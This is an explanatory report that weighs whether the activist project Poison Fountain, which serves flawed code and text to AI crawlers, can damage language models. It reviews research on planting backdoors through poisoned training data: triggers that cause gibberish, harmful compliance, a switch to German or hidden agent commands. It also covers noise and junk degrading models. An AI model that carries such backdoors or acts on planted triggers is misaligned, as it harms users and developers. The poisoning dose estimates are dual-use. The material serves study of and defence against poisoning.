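# Can activist data poisoning such as Poison Fountain's harm large language models?

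## What is Poison Fountain, and what does it claim?

Poison Fountain is an anonymous project that generates deliberately faulty computer code and text, and asks website owners to serve it to web crawlers, the programs that gather training material for large language models. It started around the turn of 2026. Its operators regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity, and they hope to worsen any model that learns from their material. They claim on their web page that "small quantities of poisoned training data can significantly damage a language model."

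The sentence could refer to a hidden fault that appears only in special circumstances, or to a model that is worse at everything. Evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other. The difference comes from how developers make language models.

### How web text becomes a language model

A language model processes text in units called tokens, which average about four characters of English. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It computes these probabilities with a neural network that has billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the developer runs a huge body of text through the network. At each position, the penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit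 as p approaches zero. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the penalty. After trillions of such predictions, the network has learned grammar, facts, programming languages and much else.

Every attempt at poisoning depends on the fact that the training procedure doesn't check whether text is true. A page that gives the wrong boiling point for ethanol changes the parameters by the same rule as a correct page, and makes the model more likely to produce the wrong number.

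Much of the training text comes from the web. AI companies run their own crawlers, and many training sets start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Before training, developers put the crawled pages through a curation pipeline. According to *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of online conflict over AI, software usually extracts the main text from each page, identifies its language, filters out low-quality pages using rules of thumb, and then removes near-duplicates.

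After pretraining, a model only continues the text it is given. Post-training turns it into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out tasks. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers and train it on preferences, where people or other models pick the better of two answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. In programming, the score may depend only on whether the code passes its tests. A model that picks up a fault from web text therefore goes through much more training before anyone uses it.

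### Backdoors and general degradation

Data poisoning means adding text to a model's training data to change how the model behaves. Stuff's *In the face of rampant AI, is data poisoning a new form* (2026) describes the added content as "misleading, biased, or nonsensical" and presents the practice as part of a long tradition of sabotage that includes hotel workers who put salt in sugar bowls during fights over labour rights.

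Poison Fountain's stated aim is general degradation, which means making a model worse across ordinary use, with no particular phrase or situation needed to trigger the harm. Much of the security research on language models instead concerns backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only when such a trigger is present. With a backdoor, "The point is precision rather than chaos", as TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* puts it. For example, an attacker might try to make a coding model write insecure programs only when a certain comment appears at the top of a file. The attacker wants the model to work normally the rest of the time, because developers would be unlikely to release one that was visibly broken.

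A little arithmetic shows why the two may need very different amounts of poison. Suppose that pretraining worked perfectly, so that the model's probabilities matched the frequencies in its training data. Then, for any given context,

P(next token) = (1 − s) × P(next token in clean text) + s × P(next token in poison),

where s is the share of poison among the training passages in which that context occurs. If the context contains a trigger phrase that occurs nowhere else on the web, s is close to 1, and the poison has no competition even if it makes up a millionth of the whole training set. In an ordinary context s is roughly the overall poison rate. If one in ten thousand passages about the Earth's radius gives a wrong figure, this idealised model gives the wrong figure about once in ten thousand times.

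Real networks generalise from one passage to another as well as matching frequencies. This might spread the harm from wrong text or reduce it, and we would need experiments to find out which. There are also intermediate cases, because on an obscure subject with few accurate pages, a handful of false ones can be a large share. Still, the calculation is a reason not to assume that a result about triggers also applies to general degradation.

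### The project's history

Zhang and colleagues date Poison Fountain's release to December 2025, while the news site Futurism reported on 12 January 2026 that it had launched the previous week. By then, the technology site The Register had spoken to someone inside the project, who said that its members work for major US AI companies. That claim has been repeated since, but it rests on one anonymous source and remains unconfirmed.

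The statement on the project's website begins, "We agree with Geoffrey Hinton: machine intelligence is a threat to the human species". Hinton is a British computer scientist whose work on neural networks helped found the field, and he now warns about its dangers. The group also declares a wish to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". "What's left is weapons," the insider told The Register, explaining that the group had not settled for campaigning because the technology had already spread worldwide and regulation could not stop it.

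This sets Poison Fountain somewhat apart from other resistance to AI crawlers. Many artists who alter their images before posting them object to companies taking their work without consent or payment, and might be content if the companies asked. In *Poison Fountain*, a Hacker News discussion started by the user atomic128 in January 2026, one participant similarly saw the project as a way to make companies pay for good data. Another replied that the site's message seemed simpler, that AI is a threat and this is how to push back.

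In the same discussion, one supporter made the best case for the strategy, arguing that a period in which AI is worse gives people that much more time for "a real action". Critics answered that developers would carry on with less stable and less safe models, and that someone might die after taking medical advice from one of them. Another objection was that a public supply of poison would teach the large companies to filter better, and so strengthen their position. None of these objections is evidence about whether the poison works, and the last two conflict, since one depends on the poison harming models and the other on developers learning to remove it.

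When a crawler visits a participating website, the site fetches a page from the project's feed and serves it as its own. The feed produces a new page for every request, so there is no fixed list of files to block. In atomic128's thread, a commenter pasted in a sample and asked whether anybody could find the errors at a glance. The sample is a program meant to calculate how large the Earth looks from a satellite. It gives the Earth's mean radius as 7,381 kilometres (the true figure is about 6,371) and then subtracts the satellite's altitude from the radius instead of adding it, which places the satellite below the ground. The next line takes the arcsine of a number greater than 1, which does not exist, so the program would stop with an error.

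Other mistakes are harder to notice. Zhang and colleagues reproduce a fluent baseball report about the "Fort Worth Astros", a team that does not exist. They found at least one defect in about two thirds of the documents they audited.

The developer set up a subreddit (a Reddit forum) in February 2026 to announce the service. Tools built around it include Miasma, which forwards crawlers' requests to the feed, and Slopinator, which packages poisoned code into repositories and uploads them to the code-sharing site GitHub. The service was still running in August 2026, when Zhang and colleagues collected their sample.

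The project drew wide attention in April, though people had already been quoting its page's sentence about small quantities. The public mood helped the claim spread. *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise* (Nolan, 2026) reported an NBC News poll from March in which 26% of voters viewed AI positively and 46% negatively. Stuff's article on poisoning as civil disobedience appeared on 15 April. On 20 April another Hacker News user, speckx (2026), posted a blogger's round-up of anti-AI activity under the title *AI Resistance*, and the post set off a long argument over whether poisoning can work at all.

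By this time the project aimed to serve crawlers one terabyte (a trillion bytes) of poison a day by the end of 2026. Plain English text takes about one byte per character, so at four characters per token, the target is about 250 billion tokens a day. This is the amount the server would send, and crawlers may not store every page they receive. It is not publicly known how close the project has come to the target. Zhang and colleagues counted what Common Crawl had kept from the feed, but did not measure how much the feed sent out.

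*Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (Gray, 2026) describes a much larger Reddit group, with 46,000 followers, that appears to be separate from Poison Fountain. Its members post invented news, and they once got the search engine DuckDuckGo's AI summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. This method differs from Poison Fountain's because an AI search summary can draw on web pages when somebody asks a question, so a false page can affect the answer without being used in training.

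### Who takes part

Zhang and colleagues collected posts from 25 Reddit communities up to mid-June 2026 and made the project's subreddit a case study. It was the only one of the 25 devoted to a single working anti-AI tool. The subreddit had 306 threads and 3,182 comments. Of the 291 posts whose author is known, 53.6% came from the developer, who also wrote 22.9% of the comments. Between February and June, the developer announced 11 new versions of the generator. Each took effect in the feed immediately, without any action from website owners already connected to it.

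Claims that the poison works appear in 39.5% of the threads and doubts in 16.3%. These figures don't measure how many members hold each view, because a thread can contain both a claim and a doubt, and one person, who has every reason to call the tool effective, started more than half of the threads. Still, some people express doubts even among those who chose to join.

The researchers conclude that this kind of poisoning depends on a few developers who keep a shared service running, while the other participants mostly spread the word, discuss it or raise doubts. That seems right for Reddit, but the data would miss a website owner who connects a server to the feed and never posts about it. The conclusion is also a little hard to reconcile with the earlier claim that several members work at AI companies. The subreddit shows one very active developer, but it doesn't show who else may be involved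 privately.

Data poisoning is rare within the wider opposition to AI. Across all 25 communities, the researchers identified 3,312 posts that discussed or proposed concrete action against AI, and only 151 (4.6%) involved data poisoning. Poison Fountain was mentioned 64 times and accounts for nearly all the poisoning posts that name a tool. Nightshade, a program artists use to alter their images to mislead image generators, was mentioned 465 times.

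### The evidence offered for the claim

SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* reports that the project was inspired by other people's research showing that a small amount of malicious data can seriously impair a model. Participants in the January discussion identified this research as an October 2025 study in which Anthropic and its collaborators used 250 poisoned documents to plant a backdoor in language models of several sizes. Headlines such as Nolan's (2025) *A small amount of bad data can ‘poison’ even the largest AI* had already brought the finding to a general audience.

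The 250-document study supports a weaker version of the claim, that a small number of documents can affect a large model. It does not show that small quantities of assorted errors make a model worse in general. The models in the study produced gibberish when they met the trigger phrase and were supposed to behave normally otherwise, which is a backdoor as defined above. Poison Fountain can produce any number of documents, but its pages have no trigger and no single behaviour to plant. A commenter in atomic128's thread noticed this within hours, and asked how poison that is different every time could achieve any specific, measurable effect.

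Supporters have also pointed to "model collapse", the deterioration that researchers have observed when models learn from the output of earlier models. Critics in the same thread replied that this assumes developers take no care over their data, and that new models kept getting better. Model collapse also involves training on machine-written text over successive generations, which is quite different from training on a very large collection that contains a few wrong pages.

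Training one model with the project's own output and one without it, then comparing them, would settle the matter. Neither Futurism nor SC Media mentions such a test by the project, and Zhang and colleagues state that they did not train any models on what they collected.

### From web page to damaged model

Without that experiment, this report has to judge each part of the claim on its own evidence. Poison Fountain can damage a model that people use only if crawlers collect its pages, the pages survive curation, training on them changes the model, the change outlasts post-training, and the developers fail to notice and undo it.

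Crawling and curation together determine the dose. If the feed serves V tokens, crawlers store a fraction c of them, a fraction k of those survives curation, and the finished training set holds T tokens in all, then the poison rate by tokens is

poison rate = V × c × k / T.

The terabyte target concerns only V. Even a very large V has little effect if c or k is close to zero, and T is trillions of tokens for a large model.

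Activists and their critics argue most about whether data curation removes the poison. Zhang and colleagues examined 43 Reddit threads with testable claims about the output of poisoning tools and crawler tarpits (software that traps a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages, mainly to waste its time and bandwidth). In 11 threads users claimed that the output gets past training-data filters, and in 16 they expected the filters to remove it, but in only five did they take any position on whether it reaches training sets. The confident view on Hacker News was that search engines have used simple word statistics to discard machine-made spam for twenty years, and that the same methods would catch this. The code sample with the misplaced satellite is a hard case for that view, because its vocabulary and layout are those of ordinary code and its errors lie in a few numbers and symbols. The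 commenter who posted it was replying to a different suggestion, that companies clean their training data and could even have a language model look for the poison.

A more general argument against the project, made in the April thread, is that anyone can obtain the poison and use it to train a detector. Others objected that a model can't learn to spot every difference between two kinds of text. The person who made the argument conceded this in general, but replied that a detector need not be precise, because a developer can throw away some good text along with the bad. The thread left open how much good text a developer would be willing to lose, which may be what matters for code that looks normal.

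The 250-document study does not establish how many surviving pages it would take to degrade a model's general performance. Post-training is a further obstacle. Several commenters in January argued that most recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, which poisoned web pages cannot affect. One of them added that developers still need to retrain the underlying model on recent text to keep it up to date, and that each retraining is another opportunity for poisoned pages to affect it.

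Finally, developers test their models and can go back to an earlier version of the data if a new one does worse. A participant in speckx's thread argued that companies fix what they have a commercial reason to fix, and nobody is paid to make sure that a model is right about speedrunning the video game *Dark Souls*, so poison on such a subject might stay in place indefinitely. Someone replied that if nobody cares about the subject, the poisoning does not matter either, but the people who play the game presumably do care. Such gaps in testing are not much help to Poison Fountain, however, because it wants to make models worse at ordinary work such as programming, where developers test the most.

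## How few poisoned documents have researchers needed to change a model?

The figure of 250 documents comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They held the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the size of the model and its training data. Before that, researchers had usually measured poison as a percentage of the training data. If an attacker had to poison a set percentage, large models would be fairly safe from outsiders, because even 0.1% of a trillion tokens is a billion tokens.

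### The experiment with 72 models

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computing, so the smallest model trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, which made eight combinations of model size and dataset size. For each combination, they tested 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents placed at random positions in the data, and they repeated each test with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

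The researchers planted a very simple backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. They chose this backdoor partly because gibberish can be tested for in a model fresh from pretraining, whereas many other backdoors show up reliably only after further training.

To measure gibberish they used perplexity, which is built from the same penalty that drives training. For a text of n tokens, where pᵢ is the probability that a model gives to the i-th token,

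perplexity = exp[(1/n) × Σ(−log pᵢ)].

A perplexity of 10 means the tokens were on average as hard to predict as a choice among 10 equally likely ones. Random text scores higher than fluent text. The researchers had each model continue 300 clean excerpts, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack because the text had visibly deteriorated by then.

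With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size. With 100, no model acquired a reliable backdoor. In the charts Anthropic published alongside the paper, the 600-million-parameter model finished with a rise of about 240 after 250 documents, and the three larger ones with roughly 400 to 500, so "near-constant" does not mean identical. With 500 documents, all four sizes finished with a rise between about 355 and 460. The two largest models behaved normally until they had trained on somewhat more than 100 poisoned documents and then changed quickly, which suggests that runs with only 100 ended too early.

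The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. For the largest model, the poison rate by tokens was therefore

250 × 1,680 / 260,000,000,000 = 420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%,

or about one token in 620,000. For the 600-million-parameter model on its standard dataset it was 0.0035%. The share of poison fell by a factor of about 22 between the smallest model and the largest, and the backdoor did not get weaker.

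420,000 tokens is roughly 2 megabytes of text. A server that met Poison Fountain's target of a terabyte a day would send that much in a fraction of a second. The project reached that volume long ago, so its effect on models must also depend on other factors.

### Why the number mattered more than the share

The design of earlier experiments kept researchers from telling whether the number of poisoned documents or their percentage of the training data mattered. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (a separate study from the one on Reddit communities), trained models of five sizes, up to 7 billion parameters, on the same 100 billion tokens. Three of their four attacks used a trigger, after which the model should produce gibberish, repeat private text from its prompt or comply with harmful requests. The fourth planted a false belief or a preference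 for a product, with no trigger. When 0.1% of tokens were poisoned, every attack except the one on harmful requests still had a measurable effect after post-training. The gibberish attack also worked at 0.001%. But because every model read the same amount of text, a lower percentage always meant fewer poisoned documents.

The two studies had similar results when those percentages are converted into tokens. In a dataset of 100 billion tokens, 0.001% is a million tokens, and the lowest rate that Zhang, Rando and colleagues tried, 0.0001%, is 100,000. The gibberish attack was clearly effective at a million tokens but not at 100,000. In the later study, the threshold was within that range, between 168,000 tokens (100 documents) and 420,000 (250 documents). The match is only rough, because the documents differed and the earlier team tested its models after post-training.

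Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean text, so they could separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the dataset. In the most direct comparison, between models of the same size, 600-million-parameter models learned the backdoor after about the same number of poisoned documents whether their dataset held 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens. The 2-billion-parameter models showed the same pattern.

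The idealised formula for next-token probabilities predicts something like this, because extra clean text does not dilute the poison in contexts that contain the trigger. The formula does not specify how many examples a network needs to learn the pattern, or whether a large network needs as many as a small one.

Souly and colleagues point out that larger models are more sample-efficient, meaning that they learn a pattern from fewer examples. This might offset any dilution by the extra clean text that larger models read. But the same-size comparisons suggest that there was little dilution to offset, so sample efficiency may explain less than it first appears to. Still, there is some separate evidence that larger models learn backdoors more readily. In the small fine-tuning experiments of *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters needed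 23 poisoned examples before the backdoor worked reliably, and one with 7 billion needed 15 or fewer.

Souly and colleagues' other hypothesis is that a model has to go through a certain number of gradient steps on batches that contain poison. A gradient step is one adjustment of the model's parameters, and the training software makes one per batch, which may contain a thousand or more passages. If they are right, packing many poisoned examples into one batch would waste some of them, and in tests with heavily poisoned batches the attack did need more examples. In a realistic dataset, 250 documents would be spread so thinly that almost every one would fall into a different batch, so the number of documents would be nearly the same as the number of gradient steps that involve poison.

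The mathematical analysis in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) partly explains why very rare poison can work. It considers a single artificial neuron, simple enough to solve exactly, and derives how strong the trigger must be when poison makes up a fraction π of the data. If the neuron cannot learn new features from the data, the required strength grows as π^(−1/2). If it can, it learns to detect the trigger, and the required strength grows only as π^(−1/4). In that case, making the poison 10,000 times rarer requires a trigger 10 times as strong, rather than 100 times. The required strength still depends on the fraction, so the analysis does not fully explain why a constant number of documents could be enough, and a single neuron is much simpler than a language model.

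### Other backdoors, and fine-tuning

Gibberish may be unusually easy to learn, since the model only has to stop making sense. So Souly and colleagues tried a second backdoor, in which the model switches from English to German after the trigger and keeps writing coherently. Pretraining more large models from scratch would have been expensive, so they resumed training Pythia 6.9B, an open model whose developers had published its intermediate versions. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, and the share made little difference.

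The amount of clean text the model had already been trained on also hardly mattered. The researchers took versions of Pythia that were a quarter, half and almost all of the way through pretraining, and trained each on entirely poisoned batches. All three had learned the backdoor after four batches. At 1,024 examples per batch, that is about 4,000 poisoned examples, many more than 250, but only four gradient steps. This fits the suspicion that the number of steps matters as well as the number of examples.

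The same pattern held in fine-tuning. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples the attack needed barely changed when they varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. In a formula they fitted to the results, that number grows with log log n, where n is the size of the dataset, so a dataset 100 times as large would need only three or four more poisoned examples. They caution that other formulas might fit about as well.

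They repeated the tests on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that customers could fine-tune with their own data. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for the switch to German to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and less than 0.1% of the largest.

So there is good evidence that, for backdoors like these, the required number of poisoned examples hardly depends on the amount of clean data. There is much less reason to treat 250 as a special number. In the tests on GPT-3.5-turbo, raising the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, sixteenfold cut the number of examples needed from 90 to 20. A more elaborate behaviour can require more examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an agent 161 times to take a hidden extra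 action under a certain condition. They too found that the outcome depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, but no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750, even when those made up almost half of the data.

### A harder behaviour in pretraining

Pretraining is the stage that matters for poisoned web pages, and the most informative follow-up on that stage is *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors, Javier Rando and Nicholas Carlini, with the 250-document study. The new backdoor was meant to make an agent that operates a computer by typing commands run one of the attacker's choosing when the trigger appeared.

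The team pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned data, then gave them clean post-training that included reinforcement learning. They gave each agent 32 attempts at every test task and counted the attack as successful on a task if the planted command appeared in any of them, which is a generous measure.

| Poisoned documents | Share of training tokens | Tasks on which the attack succeeded |
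|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.00005% to 0.0003% | 0% in all five runs |
| 2,500 | 0.0005% to 0.003% | 0% to 1.4% in four runs |
| 50,000 | 0.01% to 0.07% | 0.6%, 0.8% and 20.8% in three runs |
| About 500,000 | 0.1% | 2.1% to 92.7%, depending on model size and trigger |

The last row gives averages over three runs, for the more effective of two ways of writing the documents. With the other way, the average success rate never exceeded about 4% during post-training. With the more effective documents and trigger, the success rate after all the training was 13.1% in the smallest model, 51.9% in the next and 92.7% in the largest. This again suggests that larger models are easier to poison, at least when all are trained on the same amount of text.

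The rows for smaller amounts of poison come from single runs and are noisy. With the same 50,000 poisoned documents, the attack succeeded on 20.8% of tasks in a model with 1.7 billion parameters and on 0.8% in one with 4 billion. The larger model was trained on more clean text, so its smaller share of poison may have contributed to the gap, but chance could also explain it. Runs that differed only in their random seed sometimes had very different results.

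The 2,000-fold gap between the number of documents needed for this backdoor and for gibberish may partly reflect differences between the studies. Hu and colleagues used much shorter documents, of about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them contain about 50,000 tokens, compared with 420,000 in the earlier study. They also measured success after post-training, while Souly and colleagues' main experiment measured it straight after pretraining. But these differences don't seem large enough to explain the whole gap. In the 4-billion-parameter model, 2,500 documents had almost no effect, though they contained about half a million tokens, slightly more than the earlier study's 250 longer documents. The gibberish attack of 2024 survived post-training (without the reinforcement learning) with a million tokens of poison, while the command attack had almost no effect on the 4-billion-parameter model with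 10 million.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a study of how attackers might compromise agents, similarly accepts that the original finding makes poisoning more plausible, but not that 250 documents could teach a leading model a complex policy for stealing data. The experiments by Hu and colleagues give this view some support. Simple backdoors have needed hundreds of documents and complicated ones many more, though nobody has a formula for predicting the number from the behaviour.

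### When the share matters

All of these backdoors have a trigger. For behaviour without one, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) made the best comparison of number and share, in *Phantom Transfer*, and got the opposite result. They instructed a language model to strongly like something, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom, and to answer everyday questions briefly. They then removed every answer their filters flagged for showing that liking, and fine-tuned other models on the rest. The remaining answers look harmless, but models trained on them named the chosen thing far more often when asked for their favourites.

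Draganov and colleagues mixed the poisoned answers with clean ones to see how much poison the effect required. A dataset of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked just as well as one twice the size with the same 40% share of poisoned examples.

This result is compatible with the 250-document result if different kinds of poisoning follow different rules. A general liking for Catholicism has no trigger, so it has to appear in situations that the clean examples also cover. Those examples teach the model to answer normally, which counteracts the poison. In a backdoor experiment, the clean examples don't contain the trigger, so they counteract the poison much less. This seems the most natural way to reconcile the two results, but the experiment on shares was small, with one target, one student model, and 5,000 or 10,000 fine-tuning examples.

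*Phantom Transfer* also tested 11 ways of cleaning the dataset, including having another model rewrite every answer, and none reliably removed the effect. But all of the fine-tuning examples in its main tests were poisoned, as were 40% of those in the mixed datasets described above. An activist who puts pages on the web can expect to poison only a tiny share of a pretraining set.

Other research also suggests that untriggered effects grow with the poison rate. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports that a planted preference grew stronger as the rate rose from 0.001% to 0.1% of tokens. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) describes a general loss of quality, which Poison Fountain aims to cause, as a function of the rate. Both results are less clear on this point than the one from Draganov and colleagues,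 because raising the rate in a dataset of fixed size also raises the number of poisoned documents.

### What the 250 documents mean for Poison Fountain

The finding has been taken to show more than it did. *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, a short announcement from UK AISI, reports that a small number of documents could "poison" the training data of every model tested. The test was of a backdoor, as the announcement makes clear, but the sentence about the number of documents does not mention a trigger. People who repeat that sentence on its own will naturally imagine a model that has got worse.

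The researchers measured no overall decline in the poisoned models' ordinary performance. Without the trigger, the 72 models wrote text of normal perplexity. Souly and colleagues also tested one of their poisoned Pythia models on eight standard benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge. It scored at most one percentage point below the original on any of them, and slightly above it on half. Hu and colleagues used poison for 0.1% of all tokens, more than 600 times the share in the 13-billion-parameter model, but their poisoned 4-billion-parameter models still averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, against 58.3% for an unpoisoned one. These results don't prove that assorted errors would be equally harmless, because the researchers designed their documents to leave ordinary behaviour unchanged.

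All 250 documents also trained the model to produce the same behavior, and 100 such documents were not enough. If 250 of Poison Fountain's pages contain 250 unrelated mistakes, the model trains on each mistake only once. Some kinds of mistake, such as a plus sign where a minus belongs, may recur often enough to add up, but all the correct code on the web works against them.

Souly and colleagues put their documents straight into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past crawlers and filters. Anthropic regards this as the harder part of an attack. It notes that the number of examples attackers could insert was never their main limit, because anyone who could guarantee that one poisoned page would be included could make that page longer. If the hypothesis about gradient steps is right, one very long page might work less well than many short ones, but the general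 point holds. The researchers also state that they "do not demonstrate any successful end-to-end poisoning attacks", since they did not show a backdoor lasting through realistic post-training.

The largest of the 72 models had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models. The pretraining experiments that followed in 2026 used even smaller models, and Hu and colleagues stopped at 4 billion parameters. Anthropic says it is unclear how far the trend continues as models grow. For a simple backdoor, there is no obvious reason for it to stop, since extra clean text mattered so little in the range tested. For errors without a trigger, more clean text probably helps the developer.

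## Can a small share of wrong text make a model worse in general?

To succeed, Poison Fountain has to make models worse in general, which the backdoor experiments don't demonstrate. Its pages have no trigger, so a wrong line of code from the feed competes with all the correct lines the model has seen in similar places.

### What an ideal model would lose

Suppose again that the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training data, and that a share ε of the text in some context is poison. The clean text alone then ensures that P(x), the model's probability for a token x in that context, satisfies

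P(x) ≥ (1 − ε) × P_clean(x),

where P_clean(x) is the token's probability in clean text. Taking logarithms turns this into a limit on the penalty used in training:

−ln P(x) ≤ −ln P_clean(x) − ln(1 − ε).

The first term on the right is the penalty for an ideal model trained only on clean text. Whatever the poison contains, it can therefore add at most −ln(1 − ε) nats per token to the penalty on clean text in this context. (A nat is the unit of the penalty when the logarithm is natural.) Perplexity is multiplied by at most 1/(1 − ε).

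If 0.1% of ordinary Python code is poison, the loss can rise by at most 0.001 nats per token, which would raise a perplexity of 10 to 10.01.

For a rarely documented library (a package of ready-made code), poison might make up half of the training text about it. The limit would then rise to 0.69 nats, enough to double the perplexity. Wherever the false pages contradict the true ones, the model would be wrong about half the time.

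After a trigger phrase that occurs only in the poison, ε is close to 100% and the calculation gives no useful limit. The limit rises from 6.9 nats when ε is 99.9% to 13.8 nats when it is 99.9999%, and it grows without bound as ε approaches 100%.

The penalty is an average, so a model could have a nearly perfect score and still make an important mistake. For example, a program with the wrong radius for the Earth differs from the correct one in only a digit or two. But the limit also applies to each of those digits, so the ideal model gets the radius wrong only about as often as its training text does.

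No one seems to have published an experiment training a model on Poison Fountain's output, so its likely effect has to be estimated from experiments with other kinds of bad text and from what is known about how real models differ from the ideal one.

### Where real models depart from the calculation

Real models have limited capacity and training, and they generalise, so what they learn from one passage changes their predictions elsewhere. A thousand orbital calculations with a wrong sign might make a model slightly more likely to get signs wrong in general. But a model that has learned how orbits work from correct code might be less affected by the wrong signs than their frequency suggests.

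Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only matched frequencies would give half its probability to the correct solution and half to all the possible errors combined. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution a probability of 59%. When the errors all followed a single false rule, that fell to 48.8%, so the model did not favor the correct solution. Models with 26 million parameters or fewer did not favor it in either case.

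Random errors also do less harm because they differ from each other. If half of all pages about the Earth's radius are wrong but each wrong page gives a different figure, the true figure is still by far the most common. A model that always chose the most probable answer would then be right every time. Krestnikov warns that this effect makes many experiments exaggerate models' preference for truth, but it still protects the user.

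The mistakes in published samples of Poison Fountain's output vary widely, so they are closer to random errors. However, these experiments used small models and artificial problems, and the result doesn't always hold. In a different set of problems, models slightly favored the correct rule over one consistent false rule. In models with 418 million to 3 billion parameters, the share for the correct solution fell from 55% to 43% when the choice of error followed a pattern the model could learn.

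Halder and colleagues came closest to measuring general degradation during pretraining. They trained models with 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters on web text with different shares of poison, and compared each with a clean model of the same size and amount of training. Their poison consisted of chats in which a trigger preceded either gibberish or text in French. But they tested the models on clean text, so they were measuring harm to ordinary use. If Δ is the relative rise in perplexity, their results roughly fit

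Δ ≈ C × ε^a,

where ε is the poison rate by tokens, and C and a depend on the size of the model and how far it has trained.

The trigger marks this poison, so an ideal model could easily separate it from ordinary text, and Δ would be almost zero. The measured rise suggests that some harm spread from poisoned passages to ordinary ones. Part of the rise may instead occur because a poisoned model is trained on a slightly smaller amount of clean text in the same number of steps.

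The exponent a determines how quickly the harm disappears as poison gets rarer. If a is 2, poison that is ten times rarer does a hundredth of the harm. Halder and colleagues prove that a is generally 2 when the penalty varies smoothly and the clean model is at its optimum, because small changes to the parameters hardly change the penalty there. Their language models had exponents that were not whole numbers, so they looked for an explanation in a much simpler statistical model that they could solve exactly.

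In that simpler model, the exponent a depends on how much clean data there is for each thing to be learned. In one typical setting, a is 1 when clean data is ample and 0.5 when it is scarce. Making the poison a hundred times rarer then reduces the harm a hundredfold in the ample case but only tenfold in the scarce one. When clean data is scarce, there may be almost none to outweigh a single poisoned example. This is consistent with the case of the rarely documented library, but applying the simpler model to real language models depends on assumptions that Halder and colleagues have not established.

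Both C and a were higher in their larger models. A higher C means more harm at high poison rates, while a higher a means the harm falls off faster as the rate goes down. So large models could be more fragile than small ones under heavy poisoning and less fragile under light poisoning. Halder and colleagues used higher poison rates than backdoor researchers do, and they caution that the same law may not hold at very low rates. Those are the rates a web activist is most likely to achieve.

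### Noise and junk

Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, tested the crudest kind of bad text, random noise. They added random tokens to an 8-billion-token collection of web text and pretrained models the size of OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 (124 million parameters). Average prediction loss on clean text rose by 0.2% with 5% noise and by about 1% with 20% noise. The gap narrowed when they compared models that had done the same amount of training on clean data, so part of the rise came from the noisy models having trained on a smaller amount of clean text.

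These figures are well within the calculated limit. Models of this size usually have a penalty of around 3 nats per token, so a 0.2% rise is about 0.006 nats, while the limit is −ln(1 − 0.05), or about 0.051 nats. On text from Wikipedia and the research archive arXiv, the models trained with noise did slightly better than the clean one.

Ru and colleagues also tested the models on four text-classification tasks. With a simple classifier on top, average accuracy was 71.2% for the clean model, and 71.3%, 71.1% and 71.3% for the models with 1%, 5% and 20% noise. They still warn that noise can do harm that doesn't show up in the penalty. When they drew the noise from a narrow range of tokens, the penalty rose less than with ordinary noise, but accuracy fell to 69.8%. Accuracy didn't drop this way with a slightly more complex classifier, so this is fairly weak evidence of hidden harm.

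The results are reassuring about random tokens, but less so about plausible errors. Random tokens look nothing like English, so a model can learn to treat them as a separate kind of text. This is harder with a program that has normal names and layout but one wrong constant.

Junk text at least looks like normal writing. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining four finished models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on Twitter posts. In one version, junk meant short, popular posts, and the control posts were long ones that nobody had liked or shared. In the other, a language model sorted posts by quality, counting conspiracy theories, exaggerated claims and clickbait as junk. The researchers then trained all the models again to follow instructions.

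The table gives scores out of 100 for Llama 3 8B, one of the four models. The science questions are at school level, and the model reasoned step by step before answering them. The long-text tasks involve finding and combining information in long documents.

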